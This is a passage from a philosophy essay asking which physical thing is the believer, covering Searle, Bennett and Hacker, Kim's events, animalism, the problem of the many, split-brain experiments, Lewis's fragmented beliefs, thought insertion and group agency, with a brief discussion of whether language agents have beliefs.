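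On Millikan's account, the frog's state is about food, but it isn't obvious that the frog represents it *as* food, or as anything else in particular. Searle is probably right that a detector's content lacks the fine distinctions we find in people's thoughts. But a sleeping brain has the power to cause a conscious wish because of how its neurons work. If that power can give an unconscious state fine-grained content, a physicalist may wonder why other powers can't. The belief that there is water in the glass leads to different conclusions from the belief that there is H₂O in it, and these differences might be what distinguishes the two beliefs. The physicalist would then say that many subpersonal states have coarse content and that fine-grained content comes with integration.

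Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, say that Searle's only argument for the principle is that he can't think of anything except a link to consciousness that would distinguish real content from the as-if kind. They report that people in cognitive science are mostly unimpressed. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* offers Millikan's functions as an alternative, because she explains content without mentioning consciousness. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether the deeply unconscious rules and processes count as "mental". If Block is right, a linguist could agree not to call the rules "mental" and go on studying them. But that wouldn't settle whether the rules have content, which is the question here.

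Kriegel distinguishes two claims that Searle makes: that every unconscious intentional state could become conscious, and that only beings capable of conscious intentional states have any intentional states. The second claim is much weaker. It allows Ana's grammar to have content even though its rules can never come to mind, because she can have conscious thoughts. It rules out content in a thermostat, and perhaps in a bacterium. Someone who accepts only the second claim thinks that content requires a subject of consciousness, but not that every state with content is one of that subject's beliefs.

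### Can a brain believe anything?

Other critics object to ascribing psychological states to brains at all. Ludwig Wittgenstein said that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see, feel or be conscious. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny complained that psychologists ignored this when they said that brains perceive and infer. He called this the homunculus fallacy, because explaining Ana's seeing by saying that something in her head sees only puts a smaller person inside her. *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* explains that the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker took up the complaint. They hold that a psychological word that applies to a whole human being or animal can't meaningfully apply to a part of one. They call applying it to a part the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

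Ordinary language supports Bennett and Hacker's principle. When Ana walks to the shop, nobody says that her brain walks there, although she couldn't do it without her brain. Plantinga uses examples like this to resist the argument that, since brain damage impairs thinking, the brain must be what thinks. Bennett and Hacker could agree with him that the brain isn't what thinks, but for them the thinker is a living human being, which is hardly immaterial. So their principle doesn't support the simplicity claim.

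It is less clear that Bennett and Hacker have an objection to subpersonal states. *Person, Population, Mechanism* extends the charge to psychologists who ascribe representations to parts of the brain. This would be fair if "representing" the dots meant believing something about them, but Stich argues that the state which registers them is not a belief. Dennett also has an answer to Kenny's worry about smaller people. We can explain what Ana does by the work of parts that each do something simpler than she does, and explain those by parts that are simpler still, until we reach neurons that only fire or don't. A regress would arise only if one of the parts had to do everything Ana does. This defence allows scientists to say that a state in Ana's brain represents the shop as shut. If they say that her brain *believes* the shop is shut, they are either stretching the word or making the mistake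 Bennett and Hacker describe.

Scientists do attribute beliefs to the brain, sometimes ones that differ from its owner's. *Me & My Brain* (Mudrik and Maoz 2014) collects examples from neuroscientific writing, from prominent journal articles to popular books. Mudrik and Maoz call the pattern the "double-subject fallacy". It consists in treating a person and her brain as two subjects who can be in different psychological states and even interact, as in "my brain knew before I did". Few neuroscientists openly accept Descartes's dualism, but Mudrik and Maoz think that such sentences express dualist intuitions, with the brain and the self in place of body and soul. They thought the habit might also matter in court, where a defendant can say that his brain made him do it.

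Mudrik, Maoz and several colleagues later tested whether the wording affects how people judge a defendant. *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (2019) reports three online experiments in which people read about a defendant who was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or somewhere in between. The neuroscientific evidence either did or didn't describe his brain as a second subject. In the first experiment, with 609 people, guilt ratings averaged 4.28 on a seven-point scale with the double-subject wording and 4.56 without it, but the recommended jail sentences didn't differ. The small difference in guilt ratings disappeared in an experiment with a different story and 1,794 people, and again when the researchers repeated the original experiment with 1,810. The combined results are strong evidence that the wording doesn't change judgments of guilt. They don't show whether it confuses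 readers about the mind, or whether the scientists who write this way are implicitly dualists.

Descriptions that treat the brain as a second subject are often easy to reword. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga wrote that "it seems the brain knows our decisions before we do", and the 2019 paper suggests saying instead that decision processes occur unconsciously before we have conscious access to them. A physicalist who distinguishes subpersonal states from beliefs should prefer this version. If the early brain state isn't yet available to the person's reasoning, then on her account nobody knows the decision yet. If it were available to some other system that reasoned and acted on it, she would have to say that there was a second believer in the same head.

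## If the believer is physical, which physical thing is it?

It is easy to reword a sentence like "my brain knew before I did", but one argument about states suggests that a person's beliefs and her brain's activity really do have different owners. Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, held that an event is a thing's having a property at a time. Taylor (2019), in *The relation between subjects and their conscious experiences*, sets out the account in symbols. The event ⟨x, P, t⟩ exists if and only if x has P at t, and

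⟨x, P, t⟩ = ⟨y, Q, t′⟩ if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

The eruption of Vesuvius, for example, is Vesuvius's erupting on certain days in August 79. Kim used "event" broadly enough to cover a rock's weighing 500 kilograms, so Ana's believing something counts as an event too.

If Ana believes at noon that the shop is shut, her belief is the state ⟨Ana, believing that the shop is shut, noon⟩. According to the mismatch argument, this can't be the state ⟨these neurons, firing in a certain pattern, noon⟩, because states with different owners are different states. Ana isn't a collection of neurons, since she has a liver and rides a bicycle. The properties also seem to differ, because the neurons fire but don't believe anything. If all neural states are states of neurons, the argument implies that no belief is a neural state.

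Reductive physicalists identify mental states and processes with those of the brain, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains, they needn't identify the mind itself with the brain. On Kim's account, though, two states can't be identical unless the same thing is in both, so reductive physicalists still need a view about what has those states.

### Matching the person with the body

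Thomas Nagel offered a reply in "Physicalism" (1965), before Kim published his account. He proposed that physicalists should identify a person's having a sensation with her body's being in a physical state, rather than with something that happens to a few of her cells. Each side of the identity then attributes a property to a whole thing. Applied to belief, this means Ana's believing that the shop is shut is her body's being in a certain state. Her body is in that state because some of its neurons are firing, just as a house is draughty because one of its windows doesn't close.

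Physicalists often describe physical states in this way, so doing so here isn't a trick for escaping the argument. When Kim explained what it means for mental states to depend on physical ones, he meant the organism's internal physical states, which exclude things like its distance from the moon. *Identity Theory* quotes Armstrong's similar definition of a mental state as "a state of the person" that is apt to produce certain behaviour.

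The properties still have to match. Lewis suggests how they might in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, where he separates an experience from the attribute of having it. The experience is whatever state has a certain causal role, and the attribute is being in whatever state has that role. Similarly, blue may be the colour of Lewis's socks, but calling the sky blue isn't saying that it is the colour of his socks. If we extend this to belief, a physicalist can admit that "believes that the shop is shut" attributes something different to Ana than a description of her neurons would, and still say that the state with that role in her is neural.

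A physicalist could also reject Kim's account. Davidson thought that events are identical when they have the same causes and effects, and on his view we don't have to match Ana with a physical thing. Taylor objects that this makes an experience's owner too unimportant. If you prick me with a toothpick, you are among the causes of my pain, so your relation to the pain would be as close as mine. Kim's account explains why nobody else could have had my pain, because I am one of the three things that make it the event it is. But Parfit denied that an experience must have the owner it has, and a physicalist who agrees with him doesn't need this explanation. Taylor also thinks physicalists can accept Kim's account. They can say that one subject has both physical and mental properties, and then argue about how those properties are related.

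Nagel was dissatisfied with physicalism for a different reason. He thought that a complete physical description of the world would leave out the fact that he was Thomas Nagel, the subject of these particular experiences. But he saw that describing a soul wouldn't help, because the description would also leave out the fact that the soul was his.

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thought that a belief is a global state of a whole person, and that it is a mistake to look for a matching brain state. On her view, whether Ana has a belief depends on what she would say, think and do in various circumstances. She needs a brain to do any of this, but no particular state of her brain has to be the belief. Similarly, if Ana owes the grocer four pounds, her debt is a real state of hers, and physical facts may well fix it, but nobody would look for it in her brain. Baker's view therefore conflicts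 with token physicalism but not with the claim that the physical facts fix the mental ones.

Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, gives a related account, in which we say what someone believes by using a proposition to pick out one feature of their whole outlook, somewhat as physicists used the solar system to model the atom. Crane quotes a comparison with editorials, to which we can attribute a point of view even if none of their sentences states it. This helps explain how Ana can believe that the shop has fewer than 901 doors. Crane still thinks there is a psychological reality that our descriptions fit more or less well.

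If beliefs aren't inner states, it is harder to say how a belief made Ana turn back at the corner. Baker could answer that Ana would have gone on to the shop if she hadn't believed it was shut. That may be all we ordinarily mean when we say she turned back because of what she believed, but most physicalists also want to know what was going on inside her.

Nagel's reply works well if Ana is her body, and Baker's if we know what a whole person is. In response to the mismatch argument, physicalists therefore still have to say which physical thing Ana is.

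### The animal and the person

Most people who look at Ana see a living human animal, and it seems natural to call this animal the believer. But Olson reports that most philosophers think we persist through some kind of psychological continuity. On this view, Ana tomorrow will be whoever inherits her beliefs, memories and plans in the right way. Suppose surgeons move her cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which thinking depends, into another head. The person who wakes up will remember the shop and worry about the milk, so it may seem that Ana has changed bodies.

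However, no animal has changed bodies. The surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant, and the first animal may still be breathing. If Ana goes where her cerebrum goes, she leaves that animal behind. Nothing can leave itself behind, so she was never that animal, even before the operation.

This creates what Olson calls the problem of the thinking animal. The animal in Ana's chair has the same particles as Ana, in the same arrangement, and has had the same surroundings and education, so it is hard to see what could stop it from thinking. But if it thinks, two thinkers have each of Ana's thoughts, and Ana can't easily tell which of them she is. When she thinks, "I would go with my cerebrum", the animal thinks so too and is mistaken, and neither can tell by reflection whether it is the mistaken one.

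Baker's solution was that a person is made of the same matter as her body without being identical with it, as a statue is made of a piece of marble, and that the two are so closely related that we can count them as one. Shoemaker's was that the animal doesn't think. His argument relies on the view that a mental state has its defining effects in its owner. In an example that David Hershenov discusses in *Shoemaker's Problem of Too Many Thinkers*, someone is working on a long calculation when surgeons move the cerebrum to another head. The patient, who is under local anaesthetic, doesn't notice, and finishes the calculation and can recount every step. According to Shoemaker, a single thinker did the whole calculation, and since neither animal was involved from start to finish, neither was the thinker. He draws the same conclusion about animals that never have an operation, because the effects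 of their states could have occurred in another animal.

One might object that an animal can think as long as nobody actually moves its cerebrum, even if someone could. Olson replies, in Shoemaker's defense, that an operation next year could then mean that the animal isn't thinking now.

Shoemaker's answer implies that no human animal can think, and if so, presumably no organism can. Shoemaker wrote, "It sounds harsh to say that dogs are not a kind of animals", and suggested that we might introduce a new word for whatever thinks where a dog is. Olson points out that two things with the same microscopic structure and surroundings would be where you are sitting, one with a rich mental life and the other no more sentient than a tree. This is compatible with the claim that the physical facts fix the mental facts, since a world with exactly the same particles would presumably contain the same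 pairs. But many physicalists also expect a thing's structure and surroundings to settle whether it thinks.

Olson also asks why one person's hunger couldn't make someone else eat in the same way that it normally makes the first person eat. This never happens, but the obvious reason is that surgeons don't transplant brains, which seems to be a fact about surgery, not about hunger.

Another of Olson's objections uses fission, as in Parfit's case of a patient whose two half-brains are each put into a different body. The mental states of both resulting people follow from the patient's as Shoemaker's theory describes, so both should be the patient, which is impossible. Shoemaker replies that psychological continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch. Olson finds nothing about branching in the nature of hunger or belief. If we have to make an exception for fission, he asks, why not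 make another for ordinary cerebrum transplants, and say that they too produce a new thinker? I think this is a good question. Shoemaker can answer that his rule fits our intuitions about transplants, but he had promised to derive it from the nature of mental states.

According to Olson, Shoemaker's reasoning would also rule out material thinkers. When someone pushes Ana, her mass combines with the force to change her velocity. If a mental state must have its defining effects in its owner, a thing's mass should too, and then a thing must persist wherever its mass continues to have those effects. But in a transplant most of Ana's mass stays behind, so continuity of mass, unlike mental continuity, doesn't make her the patient who gets her cerebrum. Olson infers that, on this reasoning, nothing could have both mass and beliefs, which he considers unacceptable. Shoemaker could say that mental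 states are special in this respect, but he based his claims about them on a general theory of properties.

Hershenov adds that evolution is hard to understand if animals don't think. Teeth and immune systems evolved because they helped the animals that had them, but the cerebrum would not have enabled any animal to think. If we are animals, he says, one thinker began the calculation and another finished it without either of them knowing. This is odd, but the last substance in Kant's series of elastic balls was in the same position, and it seemed able to complete an inference. Someone who accepts that example can hardly reject Hershenov's description just because it divides one piece of reasoning between two thinkers.

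### The thinking part

Identifying the believer with the animal also raises a problem. Suppose the surgeons keep Ana's cerebrum in a tank for a month, and it goes on thinking and sends us messages about the shop. It would be strange to call it an animal. If the animal was the only thinker before the surgery, the surgeons created a new thinker by removing the cerebrum, and they will destroy it when they put the cerebrum into another head. But if the cerebrum was already thinking inside Ana's skull, then she and it were both having her thoughts, which brings back the problem of too many thinkers.

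Parfit came to believe that we are this thinker. An animal digests by having a stomach that digests, and nobody worries that there are too many digesters. Similarly, the animal in Ana's chair thinks by having a part that thinks, and when Ana says "I", she refers to that part. On this view, she weighs sixty kilograms only in the sense that a driver is "parked outside" when the car is.

Bennett and Hacker would say that a part of an animal can't believe anything. Crane thinks this relies too heavily on the central uses of a word. People can't fly if flying means beating one's wings, but when air travel began, it was natural to say that passengers flew, and "fly" didn't become ambiguous. Neuroscientists may be extending "thinks" in the same way. If so, "the cerebrum thinks" and "Ana thinks" can both be true without there being two rival thinkers, because both describe the same activity, and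 the first names the organ that performs it.

A similar choice between a whole and its thinking part arises for artificial systems. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. They compare the model to a cerebral cortex, but they take the believer to be the whole agent, whose beliefs are sentences in its memory file. In their main example, a simulated village, every character runs on the same model, yet one of them wants to hold a Valentine's Day party and invites the others. If the model held the beliefs, we couldn't explain why this character acted on that goal and the others didn't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like these have beliefs on most leading theories, though on theories that require conscious experience they may be only borderline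 believers.

### A subject for three seconds

Galen Strawson defends a much shorter-lived candidate. In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, he distinguishes three uses of "subject". In the thick use, a subject is a whole human being or other animal. In the traditional use, it is an inner self that can last through dreamless sleep. In the thin use, which interests him most, a subject exists only while it is having an experience.

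Strawson bets that thin human subjects last about three seconds at most, so a person's waking day contains a great many of them. Each consists of brain activity, and two may briefly overlap as one group of neurons takes over from the last. He calls himself a materialist and insists that this picture is consistent with materialism. He doesn't think brevity is an objection, since physicists count certain particles as real though they last a far shorter time. In his view, when Ana says "I", she sometimes means the whole human being and sometimes an inner subject.

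Strawson identifies the subject with the experience, which implies that Ana couldn't have tasted an orange just now instead of a lemon, because someone else would have tasted it. Taylor doesn't find this view incoherent, but he sees no need for it, because he thinks a subject who has properties at times explains the same facts without this result. Strawson can reply that Ana, the whole person, could have tasted an orange, and that only the thin subject, which is identical to the experience, couldn't have.

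Thin subjects are poor candidates for believers, even if they are subjects of experience. Strawson says that a thin subject can know algebra in any sense in which we can know it at a given moment, so presumably it can believe that the shop shuts on Mondays. But Ana still believes this during dreamless sleep, when there is no thin subject. Someone attracted to Strawson's view could say that thin subjects have experiences and animals have standing beliefs. This would fit the fact that arguments about experiences often don't carry over to beliefs, but we would then have to explain how an animal's belief influences what a thin subject thinks.

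### One atom fewer

Even if we settle on one kind of candidate, there may be too many of that kind. In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger called this the problem of the many. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equally good claim to be the cloud. Bodies and brains have blurred edges too. At any moment some atoms are just leaving Ana's brain, and nothing determines whether they still belong to it. If there are ten such atoms, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to include or exclude them, and each gives a different candidate for her brain. With a thousand such atoms, the number of candidates has more than three hundred digits.

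If Ana's brain can think, it seems that each of them can too. Losing one atom wouldn't stop a brain from thinking, and the brain minus that atom already exists. So there seem to be either vastly many believers in Ana's chair or none. Unger eventually came to think that puzzles like this favour the view that we are not physical. A soul with no parts would have no blurred edge, and there would be exactly one. He also argued that if so many thinkers were each choosing freely, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that they always chose alike.

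Van Inwagen, who is a materialist, used the idea that thinking needs one thinker to reach a very different conclusion. In *Material Beings* (1990) he argued that there are strictly no chairs, only particles arranged in the shape of a chair. Particles can hold someone up by each bearing some of the weight, so we don't need a further object to do it. But he thought that if particles work together to produce a thought, they must compose something that has the thought. Since he himself thinks, and believes he is material, he concluded that some things with parts exist. On his account, particles compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, so organisms exist but chairs and brains don't.

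Van Inwagen's argument requires the thinker to be one thing but, unlike the argument for a thinker without parts, allows it to have trillions of parts. It also rules out most of Unger's candidates. On van Inwagen's view, there is no brain and no such thing as Ana less an atom, because the particles that would make up either one don't have a life of their own. He called a life "jealous" because it can't be the life of two nearly identical collections of particles at once. He admitted that whether a certain atom is part of Ana may be a matter of degree, but held that there is only one Ana.

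Few people are willing to deny that chairs exist, and a critic may also doubt that thinking is different from holding someone up. Perhaps Ana's particles think together, just as particles can together hold someone up, and there is no further thing that thinks. The critic would have to say that "I" refers to many particles, which is awkward, but a physicalist needn't find it worse than denying that chairs exist.

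In 1993, Lewis suggested two less drastic answers. One is that the candidates share nearly all their parts, so they are almost identical, and for everyday purposes we count almost identical things as one. The other is that nobody has ever decided which of them "Ana" refers to. However we decided, the name would pick out exactly one of them, so "There is exactly one believer in the chair" is true. We already talk about mountains like this. Everest has no sharp boundary at its foot, but we don't conclude that there are millions of mountains there, or that Everest isn't made of rock.

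Lewis's second answer is convincing for belief. When Ana decides to go to the other shop, all the candidates share the neurons whose activity is the decision, so there are not millions of separate decisions that happen to agree. This answers Unger's worry about coincidence. A dualist may insist that being a subject of experience can't depend on how we use a word, and it is strange to think that convention decides which of these things feels the cold. But the vagueness concerns only the boundaries of what feels cold, and no way of drawing them implies that nobody feels it.

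The choice between the animal, the cerebrum and a person who would go with her cerebrum is less like this, because these candidates could end up in different places. "Ana" may be vague here as well, since people began using names when nobody could move a cerebrum. Olson thinks there is a right answer. But whether we need to discover the answer or merely decide on one, every candidate so far is made of matter. The number of candidates would refute physicalism only if there had to be exactly one believer with perfectly sharp boundaries, and ordinary facts about what Ana believes don't require that.

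If "Ana" is vague, so is "Ana's believing that the shop is shut", and Kim's account gives a slightly different state for each thing she might be. This doesn't create a new mismatch, because each candidate body is in the kind of physical state Nagel described. Wherever we draw her boundaries, a bodily state has the same owner as her belief.

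## How unified are actual believers?

The boundaries of Ana's body don't determine how many believers it contains. If a state is a belief when some system can reason with it and act on it, one head could contain two such systems, each with beliefs the other lacked. The most likely examples are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres.

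People argued about split brains long before any surgeon had produced one. Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018) describes nineteenth-century opponents of materialism who reasoned that the brain is double, so if the mind were the brain, it would be double too, which they thought it obviously wasn't. In 1844 a materialist named Wigan accepted the inference and concluded that everyone has two minds. The British psychologist William McDougall later volunteered to have his corpus callosum cut by the physiologist Charles Sherrington if he ever had an incurable disease. McDougall was confident that his consciousness would remain single, and he seems to have thought this would be the best possible evidence for something like a soul, but the operation was never done.

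### "Key" and "ring"

Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, and whatever appears to the right goes first to the left. Normally the hemispheres share this information through the corpus callosum. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually produces speech. Experimenters can therefore flash a different word or picture on each side and ask for an answer aloud or with a particular hand.

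In a test that Roger Sperry reported in 1968, a dollar sign appeared on a split-brain patient's left and a question mark on his right. He said he had seen a question mark. With his eyes closed, he then drew a dollar sign with his left hand, but when asked what he had drawn, he said it was a question mark. Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, discusses a similar test with words, flashed for a tenth of a second, too briefly for the patient to move her eyes. "Key" appeared on the left and "ring" on the right. She said she had seen "ring", but her left hand picked out a key by touch, passing over a ring and a keyring. She then said she had fetched a ring.

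To find a key with her left hand, the split-brain patient had to understand the word, work out how a key would feel, and search for something that felt like that. The state that guided her hand was therefore unlike the stored rules of Ana's grammar. Lövgren contrasts this with blindsight, in which people deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess correctly what is there. One thirsty patient with blindsight could say where a glass of water was but didn't reach for it. The split-brain patient acted on the word on the left, so by the standard of integration she, or something in her, seems to have believed that the word was "key".

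But nobody concluded that the two words made "keyring". This is like Reppert's divided inference, except that it happens within a single head, so the classic tests don't undermine the one-subject claim. They do show that having the premises in one head isn't enough for an inference.

### Newer experiments

Textbooks usually say that split-brain patients can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in words. In *Split brain* (2017), the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that this wasn't true of two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the patients watched a screen on which objects appeared in various places. As in earlier studies, they couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. But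 they knew whether anything had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The researchers also asked how confident the patients were, to find out what they saw consciously. The way they answered made no difference even when the patients were confident. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

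Twelve researchers with different views then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They suggest that when earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what was there. The review offers several explanations for the unity that remains. The surgery spares many deeper connections, and each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also inform each other through the body, for example when one makes a small eye movement that the other can register. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think this "cross-cueing" could account for Pinto's results without a single conscious controller. The reviewers agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to decide whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

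Cross-cueing would matter for the one-subject claim because it is more like conversation than like the cable that joined Dennis, Bill and Clara. In an experiment described in the review, a digit appeared on the left and the patient guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number was higher or lower. He reached the right answer. This looks like two people playing a guessing game, although the reviewers note that he may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it.

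Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave bedside tests to four new patients. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum, and the fourth had about a centimetre left intact at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other hand. One woman with a complete cut was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand but 4 times out of 30 across hands, where guessing would give seven or eight. The other two patients with complete cuts scored 7 out of 8 and 3 out of 4 on the same hand, and 3 out of 8 and 0 out of 3 across hands. The patient with the spared centimetre scored 10 out of 10 both on the same hand and across hands, and showed no disconnection in any test.

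The researchers regard this as evidence against Pinto's conclusion, but it isn't decisive. Their three patients with complete cuts were between six months and three years past surgery, whereas patients in many earlier studies had had much longer to adapt. Some of the numbers are also very small. One man named three of five objects held in his left hand, where guessing would give one. The researchers counted this as chance performance because it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058).

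The spared centimetre may be the more important finding. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned patients from the same new group and found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated even when only this much was left. The corpus callosum is the nearest thing in nature to the imaginary cable, and a small part of it seems to be enough to coordinate the hemispheres, at least after some years. Bekir and colleagues suspect that the brain can't reorganise itself below some threshold of remaining fibres. If so, a gradual change in the number of fibres could fairly suddenly change how many thinkers there seem to be, even though nothing else was added or removed.

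A more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, completely disconnects a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the nervous system. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* compared brain scans of 26 people who had undergone this operation with those of 24 healthy people. The isolated hemispheres kept part of a pattern of activity that many researchers consider necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Nobody can question such a hemisphere, and it can't move a hand. A functionalist could say that it still has beliefs if its states affect one another as a believer's do, but such scans can't show whether they do.

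### One subject, two, or something in between

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of split-brain patients' consciousness. According to the two-stream account, each hemisphere has its own stream of experience. This explains the classic tests simply, since one stream included "ring" and the other "key". It has more trouble explaining why patients behave so normally at home, where a second independent stream should be noticeable more often. Its defenders can reply that the hemispheres usually receive the same information because patients look around.

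Bayne now prefers the switch account, on which the patient has one stream that passes from hemisphere to hemisphere with attention. One hemisphere can apparently lose awareness when the other takes over, which is some evidence for the account. But the patient who said "ring" and picked up a key didn't notice any conflict, though someone whose single stream had just contained "key" might be expected to. Bayne admits this is the most serious problem for his account.

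On a third account, the patient's consciousness is only partly unified. Suppose "tax" appears on the left and "able" on the right while the patient feels afraid. Emotion probably depends on deeper parts of the brain that the surgery leaves connected. So she may experience "tax" together with the fear, and the fear together with "able", without experiencing "tax" together with "able". This fits the evidence that the hemispheres share some information but not all. The difficulty is that being experienced together then isn't transitive, which many philosophers find impossible to imagine. The two-stream theorist can avoid this difficulty by saying that there are two fears, one in each stream. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two experiences with the same content at the same time, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks the patient is two subjects.

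*Unity and Objectivity* (Hurley 1994) describes experiments by Justine Sergent that make partial unity harder to dismiss. Sergent showed one numeral to each hemisphere and prevented cross-cueing. Patients did no better than chance when asked whether the numerals were the same or different, but when asked which number was higher, they answered easily and accurately with either hand. They could even say fairly accurately whether the two were equal, as long as the question was about quantity, but an hour later they still couldn't say whether the numerals were the same or different. Yet if one number is higher than the other, the two numerals must be different.

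Sergent proposed that information about quantity crosses between the hemispheres, while information about the identity of the numerals doesn't. If that is right, the patient could draw one conclusion from what the two hemispheres received but not another, and whether one subject had both premises seems to depend on what the premises are about. Hurley allows other readings, such as two centres of consciousness with some of the same contents, or information that isn't conscious at all. Patients also differ a lot, as de Haan and colleagues stress, so these results are weak evidence on their own.

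Schechter argues that many disputes about split-brain patients come from three beliefs that can't all be true: that such a patient has two minds, that she is one person, and that each person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third. She thinks such a patient contains two thinkers, whom she calls R and L. R's states interact directly with one another, but they mostly affect L's only indirectly, as when L learns what the left hand has drawn by looking at the paper. Schechter thinks this is true of at least four patients and probably a fifth, but not of one known as N.G., whose hemispheres seem less independent.

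If there are two thinkers, it may seem strange that neither ever complains about the other. Schechter answers that R and L each think thoughts containing "I", but neither recognises the other as someone else or can tell itself apart from the other in the way that two people can, so she counts them as parts of one person. Her account explains both the separate answers in the laboratory and the patients' feeling that the surgery hasn't changed who they are, though it relies on a demanding view of what a person is.

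The case also forces defenders of the one-subject claim to say whether they mean one thinker or one person. If L believes that the word was "ring" and R believes that it was "key", the person has both beliefs in the sense that L and R are both parts of her, but no thinker has both. The claim about thinkers therefore predicts the absence of an inference from the two beliefs together.

### Nassau Street

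People with intact brains also fail to put their beliefs together. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs are true, the street and the railway are at least 50 degrees apart, so the third is false.

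Lewis thought his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. One contained the belief that the street ran east to west, another contained the belief that the railway ran north to south, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. From the first fragment he could have inferred that the railway ran east to west, and from the second that the street ran north to south. But no fragment contained all three beliefs, and each was consistent, so he didn't conclude that he had believed a contradiction. This explains why his muddle did so little damage. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, so if people believed whatever followed from all their beliefs together, Lewis would have believed everything.

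One subject with several fragments satisfies Ewing's and Reppert's demand for a single thinker. Lewis had all three beliefs, but he didn't put them together, just as Marcus didn't put together his beliefs about Switzerland. Lewis's later response counts against the suggestion that the fragments do the reasoning and are the real subjects. When he saw the conflict, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. He didn't treat the discovery as news of someone else's opinion. Marcus distinguishes contradicting oneself from disagreeing with somebody, and Lewis had contradicted himself, so the fragments belonged to one subject.

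A functionalist can explain why. Her theory says that believers tend to notice conflicts among their beliefs, and Lewis had this tendency even while his own beliefs conflicted. He only needed an occasion to think about the map. The patient who saw "key" and "ring" can't bring the two together just by thinking harder, because she lacks the necessary connection between her hemispheres. But some people's beliefs may resist being brought together for years, and some patients' hemispheres share a good deal of information. A theory that explains a believer by how states work together should probably allow cases between one believer and two.

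### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

Some people with schizophrenia say that thoughts in their minds belong to other people, an experience psychiatrists call thought insertion. It differs from hearing a voice because patients find the thoughts inside their own minds. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who looked out of the window and thought the garden was nice, until the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind. She said he flashed them there like a picture onto a screen.

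Her report doesn't contradict the ownership claim, because she says that the thought belongs to Andrews, not that it belongs to nobody. The philosophers George Graham and G. Lynn Stephens explain such reports by distinguishing the subject of a thought from its agent. If a doctor lifts your arm, you know that it is going up and that you aren't raising it. Similarly, the patient is directly aware of the thought, as people are of their own thoughts, but she lacks the sense of having produced it. On this account the thought is hers, and she is mistaken about where it came from.

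Having a thought isn't the same as believing it, however. Suppose the inserted thought is that the garden is full of spies. The patient may not accept it, just as a reader may not accept a sentence on a page, and then she won't reason from it. If she does accept it and starts planning how to avoid the spies, it is difficult to deny that she believes it, whoever she thinks put it there. So we shouldn't decide whose belief it is by asking who feels responsible for it, because what she does with the thought is better evidence.

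Kant's requirement that "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations is harder to apply here. The patient can say, "This thought is in my mind", but would refuse to say, "I think this". If Kant's phrase means only that she is the subject of the thought, she satisfies the requirement without realising it. If it means something more active, the inserted thought is a state of hers that she can't claim.

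### A committee that contradicts itself

Each of these cases concerns one human body. Committees, companies and courts may also have beliefs, and they pose the opposite problem, because their members are obviously separate thinkers. Suppose Dennis, Bill and Clara must decide whether to open a shop on Mondays. They agree to open it if enough customers would come (*p*) and there are enough staff (*q*). They vote as follows.

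| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis | yes | yes | yes |
| Bill | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because they match none of the four consistent ways to answer the three questions: yes to all three, no to all three, yes to *p* only, or yes to *q* only.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a group a complete and consistent set of views if it works for any consistent views the members might have, gives every member equal influence, and settles each proposition in the same way, based only on what the members think of that proposition. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group counts as an agent with beliefs if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it,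 and the ability to act on both, and if it reliably keeps those states rational. So a group can't become a believer just by taking a majority vote on everything.

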